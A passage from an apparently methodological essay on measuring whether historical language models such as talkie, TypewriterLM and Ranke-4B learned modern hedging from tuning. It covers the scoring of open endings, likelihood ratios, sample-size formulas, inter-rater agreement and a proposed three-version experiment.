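The whole-answer rule requires the most judgment. The warning about a spark means that war could come at any time, but not that it is likely, and a war between Italy and Yugoslavia might not have spread. So it is more reasonable to read the warnings as qualifying the "no" than as withdrawing it, which makes the answer a weak verdict. The Decoder also takes talkie to mean that war is unlikely, though it remarks that talkie "hedges its bets". The closing words are close to an exhortation, since they imply that statesmen should attend to every one of these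 factors, but advice on how to keep the peace doesn't answer the question of whether it would last.

The answer is a balanced argument, so a scorer can apply the test. But it is also a forecast, so even a clearly open ending would have been weak evidence of modern tuning. Levine and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model contains some information about the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. Talkie's "no" is therefore not a clean prediction from text written before 1931, although leaked knowledge of the war should have pushed the answer towards yes.

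Talkie took a position in other answers. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, it predicted in another user's test that a world war would break out in 1936. It also called talking pictures "overrated" and said they would never replace silent films, though they might supplement them. That answer concedes a point to the other side but still commits, so tuning did not leave talkie unable to give a verdict. These few answers can't show how often it gives one, because people published them for being interesting.

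Futurism also quotes Duvenaud, one of talkie's builders, as saying that the model has no system prompt, the standing instructions that many assistants receive before a conversation begins. If talkie hedges without one, the cause must be its training or the user's question.

### Which decade to compare it with

It is unclear which decade the period texts in talkie's baseline should come from. Benjamin Breen, the historian who writes Res Obscura, asked 100 instances of talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. When he asked who was President of the United States, one possible reply was Herbert Hoover, but another was that Buchanan was President and Lincoln was expected to succeed him.

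Breen thinks the genre of the tuning data shaped talkie's persona. In his view, the base model captures the 1920s perfectly well, but tuning on etiquette manuals and similar books gave the chat version late Victorian parlour manners. He suggests tuning the same base model on other material, such as Old Bailey transcripts or herbals, and expects each version to follow a different standard for a coherent answer. If he is right, two versions could end arguments differently without any modern influence on either.

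His explanation is plausible but untested, since he doesn't report asking the base model what year it was. The large amount of nineteenth-century writing in the training text could also have shifted the answers toward an earlier period. Prompt wording matters too. Breen got Victorian-sounding verse from a prompt with a capitalized "Discoveries", and something closer to the 1920s when he phrased the request in more modern language.

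A single period baseline could therefore mislead. As an invented example, suppose that writers left 10 of 100 balanced arguments open in the 1860s and 25 of 100 in the 1920s, and that talkie leaves 25 of 100 open. Talkie's rate is two and a half times the 1860s rate, which looks like an effect of modern tuning, but it is the same as the 1920s rate. If half of talkie's answers resemble writing from the 1860s and half resemble writing from the 1920s, the expected number is 17.5, and the excess is 7.5 rather than the 15 suggested by the 1860s baseline.

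One remedy is to specify the context in the question. Every question in *Chronologic*, by Underwood and colleagues, describes the source that the answer should resemble. One is what can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death, in the manner of *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York religious periodical, in 1903. The genuine answer is that the soul retreats into the germ from which the body grew, and that another body may grow from it. One wrong answer is that nothing is known about the soul and little can be affirmed. That answer would suit Huxley better than a Theosophist, so the right baseline depends on the kind of writer as well as the date.

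Essays continued by talkie's base model offer another baseline, because the base model learned from the same mix of decades and genres as the tuned model. The comparison would be imperfect, since the first tuning step changed the genre of talkie's answers before Claude judged any of them.

### Moral verdicts given on request

Yakura and colleagues collected many moral judgments from talkie for *Time Machine Experiments*. They chose 12 items from several hundred survey questions, taking eight from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The topics were:

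- married women's paid work, and women in high political office;
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia;
- premarital, same-sex and interracial relationships, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher;
- the death penalty, the spanking of children, and police permits for guns.

They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary. The first prompt asked the model to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. The second supplied that word and asked for a reason in at most twelve words. They ran this 25 times per question with some randomness, for 300 draws in total, and once more per question with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

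They then picked one completion per item to show participants. It had to be coherent, and its reason had to do more than repeat the verdict. Among the completions that passed, they preferred those that took talkie's most frequent side, used wording people would understand today, and gave reasons participants might be able to guess. On the death penalty for murder, the chosen completion was "justifiable", because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished".

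Because the prompt demanded a judgment, this procedure can't show how often talkie gives a verdict unprompted. The researchers also rejected sentences that didn't elicit an evaluation, such as those about government spending, which talkie completed with words like "large". Even if a third of talkie's draws had contained no verdict, the procedure could still have produced 12 firm ones.

A model could decline to take a side even in this format. In 94 of its 300 draws, GPT-5.5 gave a judgment about the question instead of a position on it, and the researchers then restricted it to two options. They did not need to restrict talkie, so talkie presumably took a side more often. A count for talkie, which they do not give, would allow a direct comparison between a historical model and a modern one.

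Talkie's draws on euthanasia and on spanking were split between the two sides. Each draw can give a firm verdict even when the model has no settled view across draws, and a count of open endings would miss this kind of indecision.

It is also not entirely clear which version of talkie produced the verdicts. Yakura and colleagues say in their explanation of the sampling that the historical model has no instruction tuning, but elsewhere they describe the system that participants used as instruction-tuned. If the verdicts came from the base model, they are not evidence about the effect of tuning with Claude.

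The verdicts do at least look old in content. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items, and talkie agreed with the oldest available Gallup results on five of the eight items taken from those polls. All the polls came after talkie's cutoff, and the researchers treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a check against opinion in 1930.

The participants' free conversations would be more useful for the test. People asked talkie whether every race was equal and whether society considered women equal to men, and they often objected that it supported equality in general but judged particular groups in ways that didn't fit. One researcher read all the final conversations and grouped them by topic. Sorting talkie's replies by how they end instead would give a first estimate of how often it leaves a contested question open when nobody has told it to judge.

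### How well it keeps to period style

Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's period style became more accurate after tuning, whereas it should have become less accurate if Claude's judging had made talkie sound modern in general. They trained one classifier to estimate when a passage was written and another to tell genuine period prose from language models' imitations, and ran both on models' answers to the *Chronologic* questions.

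| Measure | Talkie, base model | Talkie, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the requested date (0–100) | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Average error in date | 30.2 years too late | 12.6 years too late |
| Resemblance to human period prose (0–100) | 32.6 | 32.1 |
| Suitability of longer answers (0–100) | 12.6 | 32.9 |

Dating may have improved only because the tuned model is better at following a request to write as someone of a given year. The resemblance to human prose hardly changed, so most of what distinguishes talkie's writing from a person's was there before Claude judged its answers. But the researchers advise against giving this measure much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

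Talkie may also have scored better on longer answers partly because it had learned to write what Claude models rate highly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored how well each answer suited the requested writer and setting, and a closely related model had judged talkie's answers during tuning.

When Underwood and colleagues instead measured which of several given answers talkie gave the highest probability, tuning lowered its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions from 44.0% to 25.1%. Researchers who want to know what period text makes probable therefore have a reason to use the base model.

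A convincing period style is also poor evidence that a model is free of modern influence. GPT-6-Astra, which was trained on modern text, scored 99.3 for matching the requested date, well above either version of talkie.

Small differences in style can still affect how firmly an answer commits to a claim. Underwood and colleagues compare two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the stroke of the heart's ventricle "the real cause", while a present-day model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation "the primary driver". The older phrase implies a single cause, while the more cautious modern one allows for others. A model could learn this caution from its judge and still end every answer with a verdict, so a test that looked only at endings would miss it.

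## TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B: attempts to keep modern answers out of tuning

Talkie learned from both period books and a modern judge, so either could have caused it to end an answer without a verdict. To separate them, a researcher would want a control group of historical models whose tuning did not pass on modern preferences. TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B are the closest candidates, because their builders tried to keep answers written by modern models out of the tuning data.

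### TypewriterLM's word rule

Luo and colleagues started from period answers and found questions to fit them. They did not think it was enough to have a modern model write example answers in an old-fashioned style, because it might avoid every anachronistic fact and still choose and combine words as people do now.

Each answer *y* came from a source passage *p* written before the cutoff, and had to meet a condition:

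every word of *y* belongs to *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

Here *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage, and *A* is a short list of function words, such as "the", pronouns like "thou", conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke the rule, with some allowance for scanning errors and different forms of the same word.

They built the smaller of their two tuning sets in four steps:

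1. A judge model ranked candidate answers by quality and by how well each could stand alone, and the researchers kept the best 1,000.
2. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each answer.
3. People checked the questions for historical coherence and leaked knowledge.
4. The researchers added 30 dialogues. Fifteen came from catechisms and from literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other 15 came from Hansard for 1853–1864, with the model's part copied word for word from the speeches.

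For the larger set, Luo and colleagues trained their own pre-1913 base model to read an answer and write a question for it, as Claude had done. They ran the trained model on a large collection of period answers. A judge model then removed incoherent question-answer pairs, leaving 287,860. They tuned a separate version of TypewriterLM on each set.

The dialogues make up only 3% of the small set, but the model went through that set 15 times. A catechism has an approved answer to every question, so training on it teaches a model to give definite answers. Most parliamentary speeches have the same effect, although a minister answering a question may avoid committing the government. A model tuned on such material might give verdicts more often than period writers generally did. Using it as a control would then exaggerate the effect of modern tuning on other models.

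### What the word rule lets through

The rule restricts which words an answer may contain, but the test depends on how the answer uses them. An answer drawn from the opening letter of Hume's *Dialogues* could end "Reasonable men may differ" and pass the rule, because Pamphilus uses all of those words. But without his reason, that nobody can be sure, his reasoned suspension of judgment would read much like an assistant's stock phrase.

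An extract copied exactly from a period text can still leave out the author's verdict. Whately's usual order puts the writer's opinion at the start, and Aquinas gives his ruling in the middle of an article, so an extract from the end of either might not answer the question. An extract from the beginning of Aquinas's article on God's existence would be worse, because it would present the objections as his own argument.

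Ranking answers by how well they stand alone could reduce this problem, because a passage that breaks off before its conclusion looks incomplete. But it could also favour encyclopaedia entries that report several opinions without choosing one, since these need little context.

It is also unclear who or what composed the candidate answers. Luo and colleagues describe them as constructed directly from source documents, but also mention checking them after "generation". If the answers are passages cut from books, period writers wrote the endings, though the cutting may have altered them. If a modern model assembled the answers from permitted words, the endings could be the model's too. The researchers have released their datasets, so comparing a sample of answers with the original passages could settle this.

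### Where modern preferences could still enter

A judge model can change how often answers end open without writing a word of them. If it keeps some kinds of answer more often than others,

odds of an open ending after selection = odds before × (share of open endings kept / share of verdicts kept)

If 20 of 100 candidate answers end without a verdict, and the judge keeps these twice as often as answers that reach one, then a third of the selected answers will end without a verdict. The instructions to TypewriterLM's judge concerned quality, and nothing suggests that Luo and colleagues wanted it to favour neutrality. But they do not report how the answers it kept differed from those it rejected.

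The question paired with a period answer also affects what the model learns. Suppose the answer lists arguments for and against women's suffrage and then stops. If Claude wrote "What are the chief arguments on each side?", the model would learn to summarize when asked to. If Claude wrote "Ought women to have the vote?", the model would learn to leave a direct question open. A reviewer looking for anachronisms would have no reason to reject either question.

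The question-writer learned from Claude's 1,000 questions, so any such habit could have spread from the small set to the large one. The question-writer's period training would affect the new questions' vocabulary more than it would correct a poor match between question and answer.

Modern values could also have entered before tuning. An early version of TypewriterLM answered that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation and "expanded freedom of choice". Luo and colleagues found a possible source for the answer in the journal of the US House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. The current version does not reproduce this answer exactly. Still, a misdated volume can give a model both the fact that an event happened and a later generation's approval of it, and no rule for tuning answers would remove either from the base model.

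### How the Zurich team tuned Ranke-4B

Ranke-4B is a family of models from a team of economic historians in Zurich and Cologne. They named it after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. The team trained the models, which have about 4 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens, with data cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946.

To save money, the team trained one model on text up to 1900 and then continued training a separate copy up to each cutoff. The copies share most of their training, which would make it easier to see whether endings changed with the date. The team also kept duplicate documents, reasoning that a text found in several collections had probably circulated more widely. Often-reprinted pieces such as Addison's story of Sir Roger would therefore carry extra weight.

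Göttlich and colleagues dropped documents whose publication date was doubtful, and used the latest date when several were possible. During training, they checked that the model was learning facts from before the cutoff but none from after it. These precautions don't address how an argument ends.

For the chat versions, the team said it wanted to interfere as little as possible with the moral judgments the model had acquired from period text. The model's standing instruction was to answer as a person living in the cutoff year. The training format called the two speakers "questioner" and "respondent" instead of the usual "user" and "assistant", which may have kept out some of the associations of a modern assistant. But the team also instructed the model to give a "concise and accurate response", which could encourage it to report what people thought without giving an opinion of its own.

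Accounts conflict on how the team made the tuning examples. In their article on the Zurich workshop, Göttlich and colleagues write that they trained and tuned the models exclusively on texts available before each cutoff. But several people who read the team's technical notes in December 2025 described GPT-5, a modern model, as helping to make the examples conversational. One called this a kind of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

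Both accounts could be true if GPT-5 only selected or rearranged period text. If it wrote or rewrote answers, Ranke-4B is much less useful as a control. A researcher would need to know what GPT-5 received and produced before using Ranke-4B to estimate how often open endings occur without modern tuning.

### Two of Ranke-4B's answers

The team published a few answers from the 1913 version with its announcement. One plainly favors male candidates over female ones. Another, about homosexual men, reports that people condemn them, then describes a more sympathetic view without saying which is right.

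The answer about candidates is a verdict, but the best evidence that it comes from the period is its content, since a present-day assistant would be very unlikely to prefer men openly. Its firmness is much weaker evidence, because modern tuning can also make a model decisive, as it did in the Gemma experiment.

The answer about homosexuality has an open ending, so it would count as a sign of modern tuning under the test. The team tried to keep modern values out, but modern tuning may have affected the answer anyway, perhaps through GPT-5, or the test may have produced a false positive.

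There is some reason to suspect modern influence. Göttlich and colleagues warn that published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints", and the dominant view in 1913 was condemnation, so it is a little surprising that the model ended its answer with sympathy. Online readers disagreed about the samples as a whole. One who had taught nineteenth-century history thought they sounded like a Victorian writer, while others found the prose too modern and the opinions milder than was common at the time.

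But the period's own writing could plausibly explain the answer too. Edward Carpenter and a few other English writers had argued publicly for sympathy before 1913, and a writer surveying opinion could have mentioned them after the majority view. Such a writer could put sympathy last without endorsing it, just as Askew always put objections last without endorsing them.

The questions also differed, since choosing between candidates requires a preference, but a general question about homosexual men can be answered with a description. It would be a better comparison to ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the law should punish homosexual acts. If the model still described both opinions without choosing one, the case for trained hedging would be stronger.

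The answer is only weak evidence of modern tuning, because it is a single example the team chose to display. It is more useful as a warning that the builders' good intentions are not enough to classify an open ending.

### GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox

GPT-1900, a model of 3.29 billion parameters trained on English from before 1900, is a good candidate to compare with the control group because, according to Luo and colleagues, its tuning used answers that modern models wrote freely. GPT-1900 could have learned complete modern endings from them, whereas talkie's judge could only choose among endings that talkie had written.

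Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related, because they learned from the web either directly or through the output of other models. By that reasoning, GPT-1900 has some indirect web training even if its base model's training data contained nothing written after 1900.

Mr. Chatterbox is a smaller model trained on British texts from 1837 to 1899. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as similar to talkie. Luo and colleagues do not describe how Mr. Chatterbox was tuned. Before grouping it with GPT-1900, a researcher should confirm from its builder's records that modern models wrote its example answers.

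Mr. Chatterbox may be too weak to be useful in any case. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 492 events from before its cutoff, it gave the right year and some other correct information for only one. A model that weak may fail to carry an argument through to its conclusion, and a scorer could mistake that failure for suspended judgment.

### What separates the models besides tuning

The simplest test would compare the share of balanced answers that end without a verdict in TypewriterLM and in GPT-1900. If GPT-1900 had the higher share, the modern answers in its tuning could be the reason, but so could the many other differences between the models.

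| Model | Parameters | Training text | Part played by modern models in tuning | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, small set | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | ranked answers, wrote questions | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | wrote the first 1,000 questions, filtered pairs | 6.2% |
| Ranke-4B | about 4 billion | up to 1913–1946 | accounts conflict | not tested |
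| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | up to 1900 | wrote answers | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | unconfirmed | 0.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | up to 1930 | judged answers, took part in conversations | 34.5% |

The recall figures come from Luo and colleagues, who counted an answer only if it gave the right year and correct information that was not in the question. Talkie's score is more than five times that of either version of TypewriterLM, so its answers are likely to be better informed and perhaps more coherent. If talkie left fewer questions open, its ability to finish an argument might explain the difference better than its judge's preferences would.

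The models' training texts also differ. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, with more American than British material. Ranke-4B's text includes newspapers and periodicals, and some of it is not in English. A newspaper editorial and a scientific treatise may end arguments differently, so the models could also do so regardless of how they are tuned.

Fluency is hard to separate from modern style, because modern judges usually measure it. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers from TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 on 376 prompts. The small-set version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the large-set version won 42.0%. Neither version won a majority, although TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900. These win rates could mean that the word rule made TypewriterLM's answers worse, or that the judge preferred GPT-1900's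 answers because GPT-1900 was trained on answers written by modern models.

A better comparison would measure how much each model changed during tuning, which is possible because both have public base versions. Suppose, as an invented example, the share of open endings rises from 15% to 45% in GPT-1900 and from 10% to 20% in TypewriterLM. The tuned models differ by 25 percentage points, but the base models already differed by 5. The other 20 come from the larger rise in GPT-1900, which was 30 points compared with 10 in TypewriterLM.

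This calculation removes the effect of differences in size and training text only if that effect is the same before and after tuning. A larger model might, for example, learn the habits in its tuning data more thoroughly. Tuning the same base model both ways would avoid that problem.

The large-set version of TypewriterLM is probably a better control than the small-set version because it apparently stayed much closer to the base model. In Luo and colleagues' prediction test, where lower is better, the base model scored 1.235 bits per byte on events before the cutoff, the large-set version 1.227 and the small-set version 1.958. The small-set version may have moved further because its tuning repeated a small set of examples many times. However, the large-set version's tuning data relied more heavily on automatic question-writing and filtering.

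However, these prediction scores are a poor way to detect modern tuning. GPT-1900's tuning used modern answers, yet its predictions became slightly worse, by about 6% for events before its cutoff and 7% for later ones. The test passages were Wikipedia's descriptions of events, all in modern prose, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model argues in a modern way.

Later releases of TypewriterLM may be less suitable as controls. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future public versions because a model with the outlook of 1913 can produce offensive answers. Depending on how they build these guardrails, the model could learn to avoid taking sides on race, religion or women's rights, so researchers should keep a copy of the current version.

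## How reliable the test is, and how to run it

Nobody seems to have measured how often a historical language model leaves a balanced argument open, before or after modern tuning, so any estimate of the test's reliability has to use figures from modern models. The most useful figures come from Osman and colleagues, who found that Gemma chose "neutral" 3.1% of the time as a base model and 22.1% after tuning.

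Those figures describe labels that Gemma picked from a list, and they may not hold for prose. Osman and colleagues also had the tuned Gemma write short replies to the same posts and a judge model classify them. Even when at least four of Gemma's five multiple-choice answers agreed, its written reply took the same stance in only 59.8% of cases. Across all the models they tested, few neutral stances stayed neutral in both formats. Whether historical models have similar rates is still unknown, so calculations with these figures show only how the test would perform if they do.

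### What a single ending is worth

Take 22.1% as *t*, the share of open endings with modern tuning, and 3.1% as *u*, the share without it. Then

- the likelihood ratio of an open ending is 0.221 / 0.031, or about 7.1;
- the likelihood ratio of a verdict is 0.779 / 0.969, or about 0.80.

Multiplying a ratio by the odds held before seeing the answer gives the odds after seeing it. Someone who starts with even odds that modern tuning shaped an answer should have odds of about 7.1 to 1 after an open ending, a probability of 88%. A verdict hardly changes the starting odds, moving them to 0.8 to 1, or 45%.

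The result also depends on the starting probability. If a model's builders worked hard to keep modern preferences out, a reader might start at 10%, and an open ending would raise that only to 44%.

Changing either share can greatly change the result. In the table, 15% is an invented figure for period-style answers, and 92% and 7% are the refusal rates on abortion that Timoneda found for Claude and GPT-5.5. Both probabilities assume even odds at the start.

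| Modern influence resembles | *t* | *u* | Ratio, open ending | Ratio, verdict | Probability after open ending | Probability after verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gemma | 22.1% | 3.1% | 7.1 | 0.80 | 88% | 45% |
| Tuned Gemma | 22.1% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.92 | 60% | 48% |
| Claude on abortion | 92% | 3.1% | 30 | 0.08 | 97% | 8% |
| Claude on abortion | 92% | 15% | 6.1 | 0.09 | 86% | 9% |
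| GPT-5.5 on abortion | 7% | 15% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 32% | 52% |

If about one period-style answer in seven ends open, an open ending from a model like Gemma provides almost no evidence. Examples such as Askew and Huxley cannot establish whether the true rate is closer to 3% or 15%.

A verdict is strong evidence only against an influence that usually declines to judge. If the suspected influence behaves as Claude does on abortion, one verdict lowers the probability of that influence from 50% to 8% or 9%. But the model might have learned from something more like GPT-5.5, in which case an open ending would make modern tuning slightly less likely, the opposite of what the test assumes.

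Weak evidence can add up over several answers. With the Gemma figures, ten independent verdicts in a row have a combined ratio of 0.80^10, or about 0.11, which lowers a probability of 50% to 10%. If *u* is 15%, the same ten verdicts lower it only to 29%.

Some open endings from a model known to have had modern tuning would have occurred without it. If tuning turns verdicts into open endings but never the reverse, it caused a share of (*t* − *u*) / *t* of the open endings. That share is 86% when *u* is 3.1%, and 32% when *u* is 15%.

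### How many answers a comparison needs

Comparing the rates of two models is more practical than diagnosing single answers. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares of open endings, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

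A researcher needs about 47 answers per model to distinguish a 3.1% rate of open endings from a 22.1% rate. The researcher would expect one or two open endings from the first model and about ten from the second. Distinguishing 15% from 22.1% takes about 470 answers per model. With only 47, a researcher would detect that smaller difference about one time in seven.

The formula assumes independent answers. If a model answers each question *m* times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, the researcher needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the number needed triples from 470 to 1,410, spread over 282 questions. Asking 470 different questions once each would give the same precision with a third of the scoring.

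### A scoring scheme

Scorers should see the question along with the answer. They first check that the answer gives reasons on more than one side, then read to the end and choose one of six labels. An answer that breaks off before reaching another side still gets the last label.

| Label | What the answer contains | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ruling | a direct answer to the question, however mild | verdict |
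| Exhortation | a call to act in a way that settles the question | verdict |
| Reported vote or judgment | the decision of an assembly, audience or court on the question | verdict |
| Reasoned suspension | an argument that no answer is justified, for example because the evidence is equal or lacking | open ending |
| Unexplained deferral | considerations and then a stop, or an appeal to circumstances, values or the reader with no argument that this is the right conclusion | open ending |
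| Cut off or incoherent | text that stops in mid-argument or loses the question | neither |

A verdict must settle the question the tester asked. It counts wherever it appears in the answer, unless it is withdrawn later. If a report of a vote is followed by disagreement with it, the disagreement is the verdict. Scorers should also mark weak verdicts, such as talkie's "no" about a second world war, so a researcher can check whether the result depends on them.

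Timoneda's classifier has a useful label for answers that present one side as the obvious or mainstream view without calling it an opinion. Period writers often did this, and such answers count as explicit rulings under the scheme.

Suppose the question is whether the law should abolish capital punishment. One invented answer runs:

> Some contend that the gallows alone restrains the murderer, and that to spare him is to wrong his victim. Yet juries who dread hanging an innocent man will acquit a guilty one, and a penalty so seldom inflicted restrains nobody. The law ought therefore to give it up. Experienced men differ on how long a murderer should be confined instead, and that question may safely be left to them.

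Another runs:

> The friends of the gallows maintain that no other punishment is so much feared. Their opponents reply that an innocent man, once hanged, cannot be recalled. There is weight in both contentions, and the view a man takes of them will commonly depend upon what he conceives to be the purpose of punishment.

The words "ought therefore to give it up" make the answer about juries an explicit ruling. The answer's last sentence leaves a separate question, the length of prison terms, for others to decide.

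The answer about the purpose of punishment is an unexplained deferral, despite its old-fashioned phrasing. It names something the choice depends on but gives no reason why the writer could not go on to choose. It would have been a reasoned suspension if it had ended by saying that no country had kept reliable counts of murders before and after abolition, so nobody could know whether hanging prevented them.

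### How well scorers agree

Researchers who label texts often report a statistic called kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, has a similar scale.

The closest precedent for finding a verdict comes from argument mining, the study of how to identify claims and reasons in text. For *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), three people labelled 80 student essays from an online forum, marking each writer's "major claim", or standpoint on the topic. They agreed 97.9% of the time on whether a sentence contained a major claim. Chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because most sentences do not contain one. Kappa, which corrects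 for chance agreement, was 0.877 for major claims and 0.635 for the claims that support or oppose them.

The labellers read each essay to the end before marking anything, because an earlier study had found that knowing the writer's stance improved agreement. They usually found the main claim in the introduction or the conclusion. Both are reasons to score the whole answer. But these students were writing to persuade, so their essays nearly always had a standpoint. Deciding that an answer has no standpoint is a different and probably harder task.

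Agreement also drops when people have to interpret a claim they have found. Three people labelling scholarly prose for *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim, but 0.46 on what relation the claim asserted between its terms.

Sorting texts into support, opposition and neutrality can be harder still. Four graduate students did this with 40 statements for *Beyond Polarization* (2026), and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. People did better on news about the war in Ukraine, where *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between two people. The kappas between each person and a judge model were 0.62 and 0.58.

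*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on chatbot answers. Three people rated 200 written answers on a five-point scale of political stance. On average, pairs of raters gave the same score 54.5% of the time and agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral 75.9% of the time. One rater used the middle of the scale more than the others, apparently for answers that hedged. This kind of disagreement would change a count of open endings.

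Models have trouble with the same texts as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), average agreement between 13 models and a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models labelling scientific prose had the most difficulty with hedged or ambiguous passages.

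Judge models may be least reliable on the answers that matter most. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three judge models score every answer. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral 70–78% of the time for open-weight models (which anyone can download), but only 40–58% of the time for closed assistants such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The human raters saw answers only from open-weight models, so their ratings can't show which judge was right about the closed ones.

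Two judges can also agree with each other more than with a person. Timoneda's judges chose the same label for 93.9% of answers. He then ran them on 700 pilot-study answers that he had already scored by hand. The judges excluded 555 of these, nearly all as refusals, but he had scored 208 of the 555 as slightly favoring legal abortion. He was scoring which side an answer favored, and an answer can favor one side without giving a verdict. Still, some of the 208 may contain weak verdicts that the judges missed.

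Small scoring errors weaken the test considerably because verdicts are much more common than open endings. Suppose scorers mislabel 10% of verdicts as open endings and 10% of open endings as verdicts. True open-ending shares of 3.1% and 22.1% are then measured as 12.5% and 27.7%. The likelihood ratio of an open ending falls from 7.1 to 2.2, and the comparison requires 108 answers per model instead of 47.

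Averaging over many answers removes some of the noise. The three models that labelled scientific prose ranked whole articles almost identically, although they agreed less about single quotations. Averaging does not help if a judge consistently draws the line in the wrong place. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, changing a contested term sometimes moved a model's answer to the other side of neutral. In written answers from open-weight models, this happened 7.8% to 20.5% of the time, depending on the judge. The share of open endings also depends on where a judge draws a similar line, so a researcher should report it separately for each judge.

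The sample used to check the judges needs to contain enough open endings. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, a person and five judge models labelled the same 27 passages for prejudice, and the person found it in only three. Kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.47 across the judges, and changing a single label could move it by more than 0.1. A random sample of 100 answers from a model that leaves 3.1% of its answers open would have the same problem, because it would contain only about three open endings. The sample should therefore include extra answers that at least one judge called open.

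### Answers that break off

A weak model may never reach a verdict because it has drifted off topic. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a Polish model with 107 million parameters continued a story about an old count on an autumn evening. Within four lines, the scene had changed to a meeting about managing a bank, and the count had become a mayor. A scorer could easily miscount an essay that drifts like this as one with an open ending.

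Length limits can cause the same error. Osman and colleagues capped answers at 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. That is enough for a label or a short reply, but a balanced essay might need more to reach its conclusion.

Counting broken answers as open endings could even reverse a result. Here are invented figures for 100 answers from each version of a model:

| | Verdict | Open ending | Cut off or incoherent |
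|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67 | 3 | 30 |
| Tuned model | 76 | 22 | 2 |

If broken answers count as open, 33% of the base model's answers are open and 24% of the tuned model's, so tuning seems to have made the model more decisive. If broken answers are left out, the rates are 4% (3 of 70) and 22% (22 of 98), and tuning has made it hedge more.

Scorers need explicit instructions on how to label fragments. The five judge models for *Wieszcz-XIX* labelled their passages in two runs. Before the second, four of them were told not to call a passage unclear merely because it was cut off, and their "unclear" labels fell from 101 to 27. The fifth judge kept the old instructions, and its count rose from 3 to 9.

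Leaving out broken answers can also bias the result, since a model may break off more often in long, two-sided arguments. The researcher should therefore also report the lowest and highest possible rates. In the invented example, the base model's true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all 30 broken answers would have reached a verdict, to 33%, if none would have.

A simple check is to raise the limit on answer length and see whether verdicts appear. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got a usable rating from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on only 48% of their standard survey questions. Most of its other answers were overviews of the issue with no rating. Raising the limit from 15 to 150 tokens made no difference, so the limit probably didn't cause the missing ratings.

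### An experiment

The basic design is to ask the same questions of three versions of one historical model: the base model, a version tuned with modern answers or a modern judge, and a version tuned on period text. If the modern-tuned version leaves more questions open than the base model, tuning has changed how its answers end. If it also leaves more open than the period-tuned version, the modern answers or judge are the likely reason.

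No public model seems to come in all three versions. Talkie lacks a period-tuned version, and TypewriterLM lacks one tuned on modern answers.

A researcher could make the missing version of TypewriterLM by tuning the same base model on modern answers. Luo and colleagues have released the 1,000 questions and period answers in their small tuning set, so a modern assistant could write new answers to the same questions at about the same length. If the tuning settings were also the same, any difference between this model and the period-tuned one would come from the answers. Testing the effect of a modern judge, which is how talkie might have learned to hedge, would take a separate round of preference tuning.

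**Getting answers from the base model.** *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that base models gave only a weak signal of political stance, even when the prompt was a text to continue. Tuning raised talkie's score on Luo and colleagues' questions about earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, presumably more by teaching it to answer questions than by teaching it history. The test should therefore also have all three versions continue the same unfinished essay, which stops just after setting out both cases. Any difference in their endings is then less likely to come from the base model's failure to recognise a question.

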